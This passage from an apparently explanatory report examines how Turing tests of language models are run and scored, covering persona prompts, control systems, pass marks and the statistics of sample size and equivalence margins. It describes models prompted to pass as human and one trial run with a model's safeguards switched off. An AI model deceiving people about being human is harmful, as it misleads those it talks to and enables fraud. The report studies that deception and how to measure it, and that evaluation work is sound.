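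Jones and Bergen reply that a persona doesn't undermine a pass. They argue that every program needs some instructions, and that a language model with no prompt would fail trivially by identifying itself as a machine. They add that surface tricks can't fully explain the results of a three-party test, because a machine reaches 50 per cent only if judges pick it as the human over half of the real people it is paired with. This is a good answer to the charge that the model merely seemed plausible, but testers still need to state the prompt, because the same models did much worse without it.

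Ben Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take". The Finnish test suggests that newer models can also work this out. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the imitator's prompt. It produced instructions to write briefly, leave some sentences incomplete, forget details, and avoid lists and constant friendly approval. This method reduces the researchers' influence on the result, and other teams can repeat it in other languages.

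Segersven and Henttonen added one line of their own, telling the model to make each answer about as long as the human's. This removed a clue that might have exposed the machine, but gave it information about the human's answers that a real impostor wouldn't have. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much the line helped, and suggest running the test with and without it.

Settings outside the prompt matter as well. After GPT-3.5-Turbo failed every live game, Zhang and colleagues ran 188 more trials using a Llama 3 model with its safeguards switched off, and the judges made some mistakes. Reply speed can be another clue. Jones and Bergen delayed each reply according to the length of the messages, and Wellyanto and colleagues made replies appear at 40 words a minute. An evaluator testing how a product behaves as sold should leave its normal instructions and safeguards in place, but one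 testing what a criminal could do with it should remove whatever the criminal could remove.

### Which control system to include

If the interrogators in a three-party test aren't paying attention and choose at random, any machine will score about 50 per cent, even one that answers every question with "hello". The evaluator guards against this by including a control system, a machine that attentive people should usually catch. If the interrogators don't catch it, the evaluator can't trust the results for the other machines either.

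Jones and Bergen used ELIZA as a control. Interrogators judged it to be human only 23 per cent of the time, so they could recognise a weak imitation, and their failure with GPT-4.5 was not mere guessing. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were comparing the witnesses with their idea of a modern chatbot, which a crude program from the 1960s didn't fit.

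ELIZA is cheap, and because its behaviour is fixed and other teams have used it, evaluators can compare results across years. But catching it shows only that judges notice large differences between a machine and a person. Evaluators can check whether judges notice smaller differences by also including a modern model with a minimal prompt. Jones and Bergen's study used GPT-4o this way, and judges took it for the human 21 per cent of the time, no more often than ELIZA.

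The Finnish test had no control system, so its 17 right and 16 wrong verdicts could have come from careless judges. The judges' opinions about colloquial language make that unlikely, because 15 were wrong and only two were right, whereas guesses should be right about half the time. The judges had noticed a real difference between the witnesses but misinterpreted it.

In New Zealand, the interrogators gave 36 correct answers out of 37, which leaves little doubt that they were paying attention. A separate check on attention is most important when a machine passes.

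### Why the two tests disagreed

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other teams have reported passes, but their own evidence for this is thin. Game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and the interrogator was right in all four games that ended within five minutes. They also mention another team whose interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten, with a limit of only seven minutes. Meanwhile, GPT-5 held up for 15 minutes, longer than the average game in New Zealand, and ChatGPT 5.2 held up in Finland with no time limit.

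The choice of model is a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2. GPT-4o, which is from the same family as GPT-4-Turbo, also did badly in Jones and Bergen's three-party games, but it had no persona there. When Jones, Rathi and colleagues gave it one in a two-party test, it passed 77 per cent of the time. A two-party test is probably easier, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o would have passed with three parties, but it suggests that the prompt matters a great deal.

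The New Zealand prompt may have handicapped the machine. It required formal language, frequent grammatical errors and replies of no more than two sentences, which is an odd combination for a student having a chat. It also included an instruction to wait before answering, but a language model can't delay its own replies, and the paper describes no delay in the software. If there was none, the interrogators may have noticed one laptop answering much faster than the other.

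The setting probably contributed too. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were wrong in about a fifth of their games against GPT-4o without a persona. At that rate, about eight of the 37 in New Zealand would have been wrong, but only one was. Either the New Zealand prompt was worse than a minimal one, or people judge more carefully when they have practised, sit alone in a quiet room and have a single game to play. In their conversation task, Zhang and colleagues also found that laboratory judges were slightly more accurate than online judges.

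The model and the prompt therefore seem likely to explain most of the gap, with the setting adding something and the time limit little. These explanations are hard to separate because the two studies differ in all four respects. A team could separate them by running an older and a newer model in the same room without a time limit, testing each model separately with the New Zealand prompt and the slang-using persona. Llama 3.1 would be a good older model because Meta has released it for public download, so no company can withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5.

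The results for GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 suggest that such a test is worth repeating now, although Temtsin and colleagues think several more generations of models may be needed first. ChatGPT 5.2, released in December 2025, is the newest model named in any of these studies, and there seems to be no published live test of a model released in 2026.

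## Choosing the pass mark

GPT-4 passed a 2024 test if it needed to fool 30 or even 50 per cent of interrogators, but failed if it had to pass for human as often as real people did. From lenient to strict, the main pass marks are 30 per cent, 50 per cent, parity with human witnesses, Turing's comparison with the man-woman game, and the rules of a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor. The order can change because some of them depend on how well people do in the same test.

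### Thirty per cent

The 30 per cent mark comes from Turing's forecast for about the year 2000. It seems arbitrary to Jones and colleagues. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, finds it less arbitrary than it looks, because it is six-tenths of the 50 per cent that an undetectable machine would score in a three-party test. He regards that ratio as a sufficient "degree of humanness", though not the best possible.

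But very weak machines come close to 30 per cent. ELIZA fooled 27 per cent of online participants in Jones and Bergen's three-party games. A mark just above ELIZA's score is too lenient to support a claim that a machine thinks, or that people can't tell it from a person. It is easier to defend as a warning threshold, because a fraudster who writes to ten thousand people doesn't need to fool half of them.

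### The Eugene Goostman case

The best-known use of the 30 per cent mark was in a contest the University of Reading held at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. There were five chatbots and 30 judges. One judge, the science writer Bennie Mols, described the contest in Communications of the ACM. In each of his five five-minute sessions, he had a human on one side of his screen and a chatbot on the other, and afterwards had to decide which was which. The rules required the hidden humans to be themselves and not to play the fool or imitate a chatbot.

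Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of the 30 judges, or 33 per cent. Kevin Warwick, the University of Reading professor who organised the event, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. He expected the objection that other programs had already passed, and replied that this contest had more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, was independently verified and did not restrict the conversations.

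Three programmers created the chatbot in Saint Petersburg in 2001 and gave it the persona of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig and a gynaecologist father. A boy of that age could plausibly have gaps in his knowledge, and a Ukrainian could make mistakes in English. The program said a camel might have three legs, and it often changed the subject. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it replied that it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from.

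Critics objected to the persona as well as to using a forecast as a pass mark. Mols asked whether a chatbot should be allowed to pose as a child, and whether five minutes was far too short. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that an untrained judge could mistake the program's wit for genuine wit, but that its evasions became obvious to anyone who knew how such systems work. A persona is fair in a test of deception, but passing for a foreign child is easier than passing for an adult who speaks the judge's language.

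Giunti has a more technical objection. According to the organisers' report, judges could also answer that both witnesses were human or that both were machines, though Mols remembers having to say only which was which. With those extra answers, a judge's verdict on the machine no longer determines the verdict on the human. Giunti therefore treats the contest as a kind of two-party test, in which the machine's 33 per cent means little without the human witnesses' pass rate, which the organisers didn't report.

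Eugene Goostman would have met Giunti's six-tenths standard only if the humans' pass rate, which is missing, was about 56 per cent or lower (33.3 / 0.6 = 55.6). In two later two-party tests, judges identified people as human 66 and 67 per cent of the time. Those judges faced much better machines, so the 2014 judges probably found the humans easier to recognise, and the chatbot probably fell short.

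The margin was also small. If two fewer judges had chosen the chatbot, it would have scored 27 per cent and failed. It had fooled 29 per cent of the judges at a similar contest at Bletchley Park in 2012, so a gain of about four percentage points took it past the 30 per cent mark. The organisers could fairly say that a third of their judges had taken the program for a boy, but they claimed much more when they called this the first pass of the Turing test.

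### Fifty per cent and the Loebner medals

Jones and colleagues think a pass mark of 50 per cent, the rate guessing would produce, is better justified than 30 per cent, especially for testing whether people can reliably recognise other humans online.

The Loebner Prize used the same figure for its silver medal. Each year the contest gave a bronze medal to the best chatbot, however poor it was. In 2008, for example, Elbot won after fooling three of 12 judges. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the silver medal and $25,000 were for a program that fooled half the judges in a three-party test. The gold medal and $100,000 were for passing a "Total Turing Test", which they say required a robot body. Other descriptions of the gold medal mention understanding pictures and sound instead. The organisers never awarded either medal, although they tried conversation lengths from five to 25 minutes.

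A stricter percentage doesn't help much if the panel is tiny. In 2014 the contest had four judges, so two wrong verdicts would have met the silver medal's threshold of half the panel.

A machine can also reach 50 per cent without imitating anybody. Jones and Bergen (2023) point out in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that a silent witness could do so if interrogators simply guess. A control system helps to rule this out, but they add that a more cautious rule would require the machine to beat 50 per cent, not just match it.

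### Parity with humans

A machine reaches parity when judges take it for human at least as often as they take real humans for human. Giunti calls this the absolute criterion for passing, and argues that it works for both two-party and three-party tests, whereas a 50 per cent pass mark works only for three-party tests.

In a three-party test, a pass mark of parity with the human is the same as a pass mark of 50 per cent. The interrogator must choose exactly one witness as the human. Let m be the probability that the interrogator chooses the machine, and h the probability that the interrogator chooses the human. Then m + h = 1, so if m and h are equal, both must be one half.

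In a two-party test, the interrogator judges each witness in a separate conversation, so the machine's pass rate m and the human pass rate h can take any values. In Giunti's example, the machine passes 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, but humans pass 75 per cent of the time. The machine would need to reach 75 per cent for parity. If interrogators were so suspicious that humans passed only 35 per cent of the time, parity would require only 35 per cent, a lower mark than 50.

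Giunti's relative criterion measures how close a machine comes to parity. It is the machine's pass rate divided by the rate it needs:

- in a three-party test, m / 0.5
- in a two-party test, m / h.

The machine in Giunti's example scores 50 / 75 = 0.67. He thinks this score is more informative than a pass or fail. It also lets an evaluator set a pass mark below parity, such as 0.6, that has a similar meaning in both formats.

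However, the ratio treats a pass rate of zero as the starting point, and even poor machines fool some people. ELIZA's 23 per cent in the three-party games gives it a ratio of 0.46, which makes it seem nearly halfway to matching a human. Evaluators who use the ratio should also report it for the control system, so that readers can see what a poor imitation scores.

Parity is the natural mark for anyone who claims that a machine is indistinguishable from a person, but careless or mischievous human witnesses can lower it. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 study, which recruited volunteers through social media, some human witnesses pretended to be machines, and each one who succeeded made parity easier to reach. Jones and Bergen also expect the human pass rate to fall as machines improve, because judges will suspect more people of being machines. A later system could then reach parity with a pass rate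 that would have been too low for an earlier one.

The complaint that only the machine has to lie is reasonable if the test is meant to measure intelligence. The complaint doesn't matter if the test is meant to show whether members of a dating site can pick out the machines, since the real members will be telling the truth there too.

### One result under several marks

Jones and colleagues' two-party study of GPT-4 shows how much the choice matters. They recruited 500 people through Prolific in 2024 and randomly assigned each to be a human witness or to question one of four kinds of witness. Each person had one conversation of up to five minutes. Exclusions left 100 conversations with GPT-4, 101 with its predecessor GPT-3.5, 100 with ELIZA and 101 with humans. All three machines are now old, but the study is still a good example because it reports the human pass rate, 67 per cent.

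| Machine | Pass rate | 30 per cent mark | 50 per cent mark | Parity (67 per cent) | Ratio to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54% | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | Pass | Borderline | Fail | 0.75 |
| ELIZA | 22% | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.33 |

Jones and colleagues had registered their own rule in advance, under which GPT-4 would pass if its rate was not detectably different from 50 per cent and ELIZA's was detectably below it. Both conditions held, so they reported a pass. They had also correctly predicted that humans would do better than GPT-4.

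The title of their paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, therefore slightly overstates the result. Interrogators who talked to GPT-4 identified it correctly 46 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. But they called humans "human" more often than they called GPT-4 "human", so they could distinguish the two to some extent. If half the conversations had been with humans and half with GPT-4, they would have been right about 56 per cent of the time.

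### Separating skill from suspicion

Pass rates in a two-party test depend on both how well judges can tell machines from humans and how willing they are to answer "human". The sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"), measures only the first.

Suppose that every witness gives the judge some impression of being human, and that the strength of this impression varies from one conversation to the next along a bell curve. Humans have one curve and machines have another, usually a little lower. The judge answers "human" whenever the impression is strong enough. A suspicious judge demands a strong impression and a trusting judge accepts a weak one, but neither attitude moves the curves. The index d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

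d′ = z(human witnesses' pass rate) − z(machine's pass rate).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. For GPT-4 in the two-party study,

d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.54) = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34.

A d′ of zero means that judges can't tell the machine from a human. At 0.34, a judge with no leaning towards either answer would be right about 57 per cent of the time, and at 1, about 69 per cent. Calculated the same way, d′ is 0.44 for GPT-3.5 and 1.21 for ELIZA.

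The table shows what would happen if judges with the same ability were more suspicious or more trusting. Only the middle row is real.

| Judges | Humans' pass rate | Machine's pass rate | Ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious (invented) | 38% | 26% | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| As in the GPT-4 study | 67% | 54% | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Trusting (invented) | 83% | 73% | 0.88 | 0.34 |

The machine would fall short of even the 30 per cent mark with the suspicious judges and would easily pass the 50 per cent mark with the trusting ones, although all three groups are equally good at telling the machine from a human. Giunti's ratio also changes, but less. An organiser could help a machine reach a fixed mark just by telling judges that most of the witnesses are human.

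d′ shows how far a machine is from parity in a way that is easier to compare between groups of judges. In a two-party test, a d′ of zero is equivalent to equal pass rates, so d′ doesn't supply a new pass mark. An evaluator still has to decide in advance how close to zero counts as a pass.

The calculation assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. In the GPT-4 study, each interrogator held only one conversation, so the figure of 0.34 combines people with different levels of suspicion, which tends to make d′ look smaller than it is for a typical judge. A three-party test needs this correction less, because the interrogator can't call both witnesses human.

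### What a rate above 50 per cent means

Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's three-party test judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human 73 per cent of the time. If its messages had been indistinguishable from a person's, they could only have guessed, and its pass rate would have been about 50 per cent. They must have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. An interrogator who knew this and reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time.

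*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* uses this logic to argue that a machine should never outperform humans, so the best possible score is 50 per cent and anything higher shows that the experimenters did something wrong. The paper applies this argument to GPT-4's score of 54 per cent. But that score came from a two-party test, where a perfect imitator would have matched the humans' 67 per cent, so GPT-4 did worse than the humans.

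The argument is more persuasive for three-party tests, where a perfect imitator of people would score 50 per cent. But a machine can score higher by imitating what judges expect people to be like, as ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have done when Finnish judges took its slang as a sign of a human. The judges' expectations were wrong, which is a finding about the judges rather than a fault in the experiment.

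A high rate can still come from a badly run test, for instance if the human witnesses are bored and give dull answers. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* describes a three-party test designed to prevent this. Testers and human witnesses took a short quiz on the instructions, and each earned 50 cents, plus another 50 cents if the tester identified the human correctly. A language model that could pass a simple two-minute version failed this one. A rate well above 50 per cent is therefore a good reason to check how hard the human witnesses were trying, but it doesn't prove that the test was faulty.

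*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) has a more extreme example. The judge, GPT-4, read transcripts of earlier two-party conversations and called the best GPT-4 witness human 70.9 per cent of the time, but real humans only 34.8 per cent of the time. These rates give a d′ of −0.94. Its size shows that the judge could separate the two groups fairly well, and the minus sign shows that it labelled them the wrong way round.

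How to treat a high rate depends on the claim. If the evaluator wants to warn people about deception, 73 per cent is worse news than 50, and the pass mark needs no upper limit. If a company claims that nobody can tell its machine from a person, 73 per cent counts against the claim about as strongly as 27 per cent does, so the test needs both a lower and an upper limit around 50 per cent. Giunti's absolute criterion has only a lower limit, and he says that GPT-4.5's result, if others confirm it, would be the first experimental pass by that standard. His ratio for that result would be 73 / 50 = 1.46, but a ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the machine is more human than a person.

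### Turing's man-woman comparison

Turing's own comparison sets the pass mark at the success rate of men who pose as women, rather than at a fixed percentage. The men in Temtsin and colleagues' games succeeded 57 per cent of the time, so a machine would have needed about the same rate to pass. GPT-4-Turbo succeeded once, which would have fallen short of any of the usual pass marks.

The comparison is between two deceivers, but with a pass mark of 57 per cent, a machine that imitated people perfectly would score about 50 and probably fail. The mark can also be very lenient if the men are easy to catch.

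The men's 57 per cent could easily be chance variation around 50, so Temtsin and colleagues say their statistics alone don't favour one mark over another. They accept that some researchers will prefer 50 per cent because the extra games take considerable effort, but they encourage others to run these games because the comparison is closer to Turing's idea.

Jones and Bergen raise a different problem with the version in which the man and the machine both pretend to be women. Interrogators who think they are looking for a man may not realise that a machine could be present, so they won't ask the questions most likely to expose one. Temtsin and colleagues avoided this by telling interrogators in games with the machine to find the computer. Their method seems better if the test is meant to seriously challenge the machine.

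### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor wrote in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a machine would have to communicate by text "at least as competently as a person".

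*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules:

- A committee of three chooses three human judges and three human "foils", who are the machine's competitors. Kurzweil and Kapor (or people representing them) have a seat each, and the third member takes a middle position. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
- Each judge interviews the machine and each foil by text message for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A full session has at least three trials.
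- The foils and the machine try to seem as human as possible, and all of them may invent their life stories.
- Each judge then says whether each of the four is human or a machine. The machine must fool at least two of the three judges.
- Each judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The machine's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.
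- The machine has to meet both requirements.

Suppose the judges rank the machine 2, 3 and 4. Its median rank is 3, so it meets the ranking requirement if at least two foils have a median of 3 or lower. The ranking guards against credulous judges. Such a judge could call all four witnesses human, which would help the machine meet the first requirement, but would still have to rank them.

These rules address most of the complaints about Eugene Goostman. Two hours is long enough to ask about a life story, return to it later and notice contradictions. The judges can also compare the machine with three people who are trying to seem human. Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found Eugene Goostman lacking, although a pass would have won him the bet. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

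The rules also have weaknesses. With only three judges, a single change of mind can alter the verdict. Even a real person in the machine's place would sometimes fail the ranking, because somebody has to come last. The general rules require at least three trials but don't say how many the machine must pass, so the committee will have to decide that, preferably before it sees any results. One session takes at least 72 hours of interviews, so few organisers could test several machines this way.

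### Matching the mark to the purpose

An evaluator who has worked out which error would cost more can use the table to choose a mark.

| What the evaluator wants to show | Suitable mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A machine could deceive people | 30 per cent or lower, with no upper limit | A fraud can do harm even if most people see through it |
| Interrogators can't pick out the machine when a human is there to compare | 50 per cent in a three-party test, with a control system | This is the rate that guessing would produce |
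| People can't tell the machine from a human | Parity, with a limit above and below | A rate far from parity in either direction means that people notice a difference |
| One machine is closer to human than another | Giunti's ratio, or d′ in a two-party test | Both show the distance from parity; d′ also allows for suspicious judges |
| A machine deceives as well as a person does | The men's success rate in the man-woman game | Both deceivers have to lie |
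| A machine converses at a human level on almost any subject | Long interviews like those in the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, with more judges | Short chats leave too little time to expose weaknesses |
| A machine can replace human respondents | Parity is not enough; compare its answers with people's | Judges can miss large differences |
| A product does its job | No Turing-style mark; test the job directly | Users don't need to mistake it for a person |

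## How many conversations are needed, and what the numbers can prove

The chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of its 30 judges in 2014, but with 30 other judges it might have fooled 7 or 14. A pass rate is an estimate, and its precision depends mainly on the number of conversations. Ten out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 51 per cent, so the contest couldn't show whether the chatbot's true rate met a 30 per cent pass mark, or even a 50 per cent one.

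### From a score to a range

Statisticians work out such a range by treating each conversation as the toss of a weighted coin. The coin's chance of landing heads is the machine's true rate, which is the share of conversations it would win in an endless test with the same sort of judges and the same conditions. This binomial model assumes that the machine has the same chance in every conversation and that one verdict doesn't affect another.

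If the true rate is p, the probability that the machine wins exactly k of n conversations is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of orders in which the k wins could occur. Suppose the judges can only guess, so p is 0.5. Ten wins in 30 can occur in 30,045,015 orders, and each order has a probability of 0.5^30, or about one in 1.07 billion. Multiplying the two gives 2.8 per cent. Adding the probabilities of 0 to 9 wins brings the total to 4.9 per cent, so a machine that nobody could tell from a human would score 10 or lower about one time in 20. This total is a P value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if the assumed rate is correct. By convention, a result is "significant" if its P value is below 5 per cent.

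An evaluator usually needs to reason the other way, from a score to the true rates that could have produced it. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. Wilson's version works well with small samples:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed pass rate and z is 1.96, because 95 per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For 10 out of 30, the middle of the range is (0.333 + 0.064) / 1.128 = 0.352. The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × 0.0921 / 1.128 = 0.160. The interval therefore runs from 0.192 to 0.512.

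The choice of test matters when a score is this close to the line. A one-sided test, which checks only whether the rate is below 50 per cent, gives a P value of 4.9 per cent and just rejects 50. A two-sided test, which also allows for a rate above 50, doubles the P value and does not reject 50. More conversations would narrow the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many. A score of 100 out of 300 would give an interval of 28 to 39 per cent, which rules out 50 but does not settle whether the rate is above the 30 per cent mark.

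### Nine out of ten

A very small test can produce evidence if the result is lopsided. Restrepo Echavarría ran ten three-party tests of ChatGPT-4, a model since superseded, with different people each time. The interrogators identified the machine in nine of them. Restrepo Echavarría concluded that ChatGPT-4 had failed, and put the probability of such a result from guessing at less than 1 per cent.

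Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, recalculated the probability. Ten guesses can turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 10 of them have exactly nine correct answers, which gives 0.98 per cent. That may be where "less than 1 per cent" came from. But a P value must also include the one way of getting all ten right, which makes 11 in 1,024, or 1.07 per cent. A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme results of one or no correct answers, which makes 22 in 1,024. This gives Giunti's P value of 2.1 per cent, which is significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level.

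Confidence intervals lead to the same conclusions. For samples this small, calculating them directly from the binomial formula is safer. If the machine wins one time in ten, the 95 per cent interval for its win rate is about 0.3 to 44 per cent, which excludes 50 per cent, but the 99 per cent interval is about 0.1 to 54 per cent, which includes it.

The result is fair evidence that those interrogators could do better than chance, but very weak evidence of how much better. A machine with a true win rate of 35 per cent would meet a 30 per cent pass mark, but would still lose at least nine out of ten games about 9 per cent of the time. Giunti also objects that ten trials with a single prompt are too few to show that the model fails. The interrogators said they recognised the machine because its answers were more intelligent than the human's, and a different prompt might have changed that.

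### Failing to find a difference

The more serious mistake is to treat a result that is "not significantly below 50 per cent" as proof of parity. The test may only have been too small to detect a difference. If such results counted as passes, an evaluator could make a machine that falls short of parity more likely to pass by running fewer conversations.

Suppose interrogators correctly identify a machine six times in ten, so its true win rate is 40 per cent. In a one-sided 5 per cent test with 30 conversations, the machine fails only if it wins 10 or fewer, because interrogators who were guessing would give it 11 or fewer wins 10 per cent of the time. By the binomial formula, a machine with a 40 per cent win rate has a 29 per cent chance of winning 10 or fewer, so it passes 71 per cent of the time.

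With 150 conversations, the cut-off is 64 wins. A machine with a true rate of 40 per cent wins 60 on average, with a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 6. The cut-off, taken as 64.5 because wins are whole numbers, is 0.75 standard deviations above that average. About 77 per cent of results fall below it, so the machine now goes undetected only 23 per cent of the time.

Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their main criterion for passing involves "confirming the null hypothesis", which means treating a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. Their results for online participants show why this is risky. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games, or 42 per cent, and the P value for a rate below 50 per cent was 0.09. It would have passed with that group because the shortfall wasn't significant. If it had won at the same rate over 147 games, as many as the version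 with the persona played, it would have had 62 wins and a P value of about 0.035, and it would have failed. Jones and Bergen don't claim a robust pass for it, since it did clearly worse than chance with students.

The Finnish test had the same problem with an even smaller sample. Segersven and Henttonen registered in advance the rule that ChatGPT 5.2 would pass if the 36 judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. The judges' average score was 0.03 on a scale from −1 (every judge wrong) to 1 (every judge right), with 0 meaning chance. The 95 per cent interval is about −0.30 to 0.36. If an undecided verdict counts as half a win, the machine's true win rate could be anywhere from about 32 to 65 per cent. A machine with a true win rate of 40 per cent would pass a test of this kind and size roughly three times in four. The rule was lenient, although the researchers had predicted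 that the machine would fail and so had no obvious wish to make passing easy.

Small samples are a problem in other fields too. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), which compares the behaviour of language models in English and Turkish, used ten games per condition and treats its non-significant results as "inconclusive rather than as evidence of absence". The same description would suit most small Turing-style tests that find no difference.

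### Fixing a margin in advance

A finite test can show that a machine is not much worse than a human, but not that their rates are exactly equal. The evaluator first decides the largest shortfall from parity that would still count as passing, which statisticians call the non-inferiority margin. In a three-party test, where parity is 50 per cent, a margin of 10 points means the results must show that the machine's true rate is above 40 per cent. An imprecise result, which helped the machine under the old rule, now counts against it.

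A simple way to apply the margin is to check whether the whole 95 per cent interval lies above 40 per cent. This is slightly stricter than a one-sided 5 per cent test, which uses the lower end of a 90 per cent interval. Llama 3.1 with its persona won 49 of 108 games against student judges. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 36 to 55 per cent, so the result does not show parity within the margin. The one-sided test does not show it either, because the lower end of the 90 per cent interval is 38 per cent. If Llama's true win rate were 40 per cent, it would win 49 or more of 108 games about 15 per cent of the time.

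Fifty per cent is well inside the interval, so the result leaves open whether the students could recognise Llama. The margin has to be chosen before the score is known. Otherwise, an evaluator could pick 14 points, which would put the limit at 36 per cent and let Llama narrowly pass.

A claim that people can't tell the machine from a human needs an upper limit too, so the evaluator must show that the true rate lies between, say, 40 and 60 per cent. This calls for an equivalence test, in which the machine has to pass two one-sided tests, one against each limit. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends an equivalence test for checking whether a model's answers match people's.

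Non-inferiority and equivalence tests can correctly give different results. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which compares ways to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator, explains that a model that does better than humans should pass a non-inferiority test but may fail an equivalence test because it differs from them. The table applies all three rules to results from Jones and Bergen, with a 10-point margin.

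| Machine and judges | Wins | 95% interval | Not significantly below 50%? | No more than 10 points below? | Within 10 points either way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 without persona, online | 32 of 76 | 32–53% | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Llama with persona, students | 49 of 108 | 36–55% | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Llama with persona, online, 15 minutes | 84 of 151 | 48–63% | Yes | Shown | Not shown |
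| GPT-5 with persona, online, 15 minutes | 89 of 150 | 51–67% | Yes | Shown | Not shown |
| GPT-4.5 with persona, online | 111 of 147 | 68–82% | Yes | Shown | Ruled out |

Every machine in the table passes under the first rule, and none passes under the last. Llama's success with students depends on a failure to find a difference, but GPT-4.5's success with the persona doesn't, because its rate was significantly above 50 per cent with both groups of judges.

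The margin should depend on the purpose of the test. A ten-point margin means accepting a machine that interrogators correctly identify as a machine 60 per cent of the time. That may be tolerable for background characters in a game, but it is a poor basis for advertising them as indistinguishable from people. If the threshold for warning of deception is 30 per cent, Llama clearly exceeded it with students, because its whole interval, 36 to 55 per cent, is above 30. To reassure people instead, the evaluator would have to show that the upper end of the interval was below the threshold.

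*TextSeal* (2026), which tested watermarks (hidden statistical marks in machine-written text), shows how to use a margin in practice. It asked people to compare texts with and without a watermark. Among the comparisons with a clear preference, the P value was 0.54. That result alone does not show that nobody noticed the watermark. The paper also ran an equivalence test with a 5 per cent margin, counting ties as evidence that people saw no difference.

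### How many conversations to run

The number of conversations depends on the margin and on two risks. The first is passing a machine whose true rate is exactly at the limit, which a one-sided 5 per cent test keeps to about 5 per cent. The second is failing a machine that deserves to pass. Power is the chance of avoiding that second error, and researchers often aim for 80 per cent. For a three-party test, the formula is

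n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p(1 − p) / d².

The figure 1.645 corresponds to the one-sided 5 per cent level and 0.842 to 80 per cent power. The expected true rate is p, and d is its distance from the lowest acceptable rate. For a machine that matches humans exactly, p is 0.5 and d is the margin:

- with a 10-point margin, n = 6.18 × 0.25 / 0.10² = 155 conversations
- with a 5-point margin, n = 6.18 × 0.25 / 0.05² = about 620 conversations.

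These figures are for each machine and each prompt, after exclusions. They assume a perfect imitator, whose true rate is 50 per cent. If the true rate is 45 per cent, it is only 5 points above the limit of 40 set by a 10-point margin, and the evaluator needs about 610 conversations. For a perfect imitator, an equivalence test with limits on both sides needs more conversations than a one-sided test, about 215 for a 10-point margin and 860 for a 5-point margin.

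The next table compares the old rule with a non-inferiority test as the sample grows.

| Conversations | Chance that a machine with a true rate of 40% escapes rejection under the old rule | Chance that a perfect imitator passes with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 5% |
| 30 | 71% | 29% |
| 100 | 38% | 62% |
| 150 | 23% | 77% |
| 300 | 3% | 96% |

A developer with a weak machine does best under the old rule by running a tiny test, while a rule with a margin gives a developer with a good machine a reason to pay for a large one.

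A two-party test needs more conversations because the human pass rate is also an estimate. If humans and the machine both pass 67 per cent of the time, it takes about 275 conversations with the machine and 275 with humans to show that the machine's pass rate is within 10 points of the humans'. In the two-party study by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4 had 100 conversations and the humans had 101. The interval for GPT-4's shortfall runs from about zero to 27 points, so the study can't show that GPT-4 was within 10 points of the humans.

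Showing that a machine fails can take far fewer conversations than showing that it passes. In New Zealand, GPT-4-Turbo fooled one of 37 interrogators. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is about 0.5 to 14 per cent, well below all the usual pass marks.

Evaluators can also use this arithmetic to check published claims. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies it to claims that shrinking a model leaves its performance unchanged. If the sample is too small for the margin, the audit labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion", without calling it false. With a 10-point margin, Llama's 108 games against students would get that label, since the formula requires 155.

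### Several verdicts from one judge

The formula counts every conversation as a separate piece of evidence. But judges who trust chatty strangers may trust them every time, so five verdicts from one judge tell an evaluator less than one verdict from each of five judges. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

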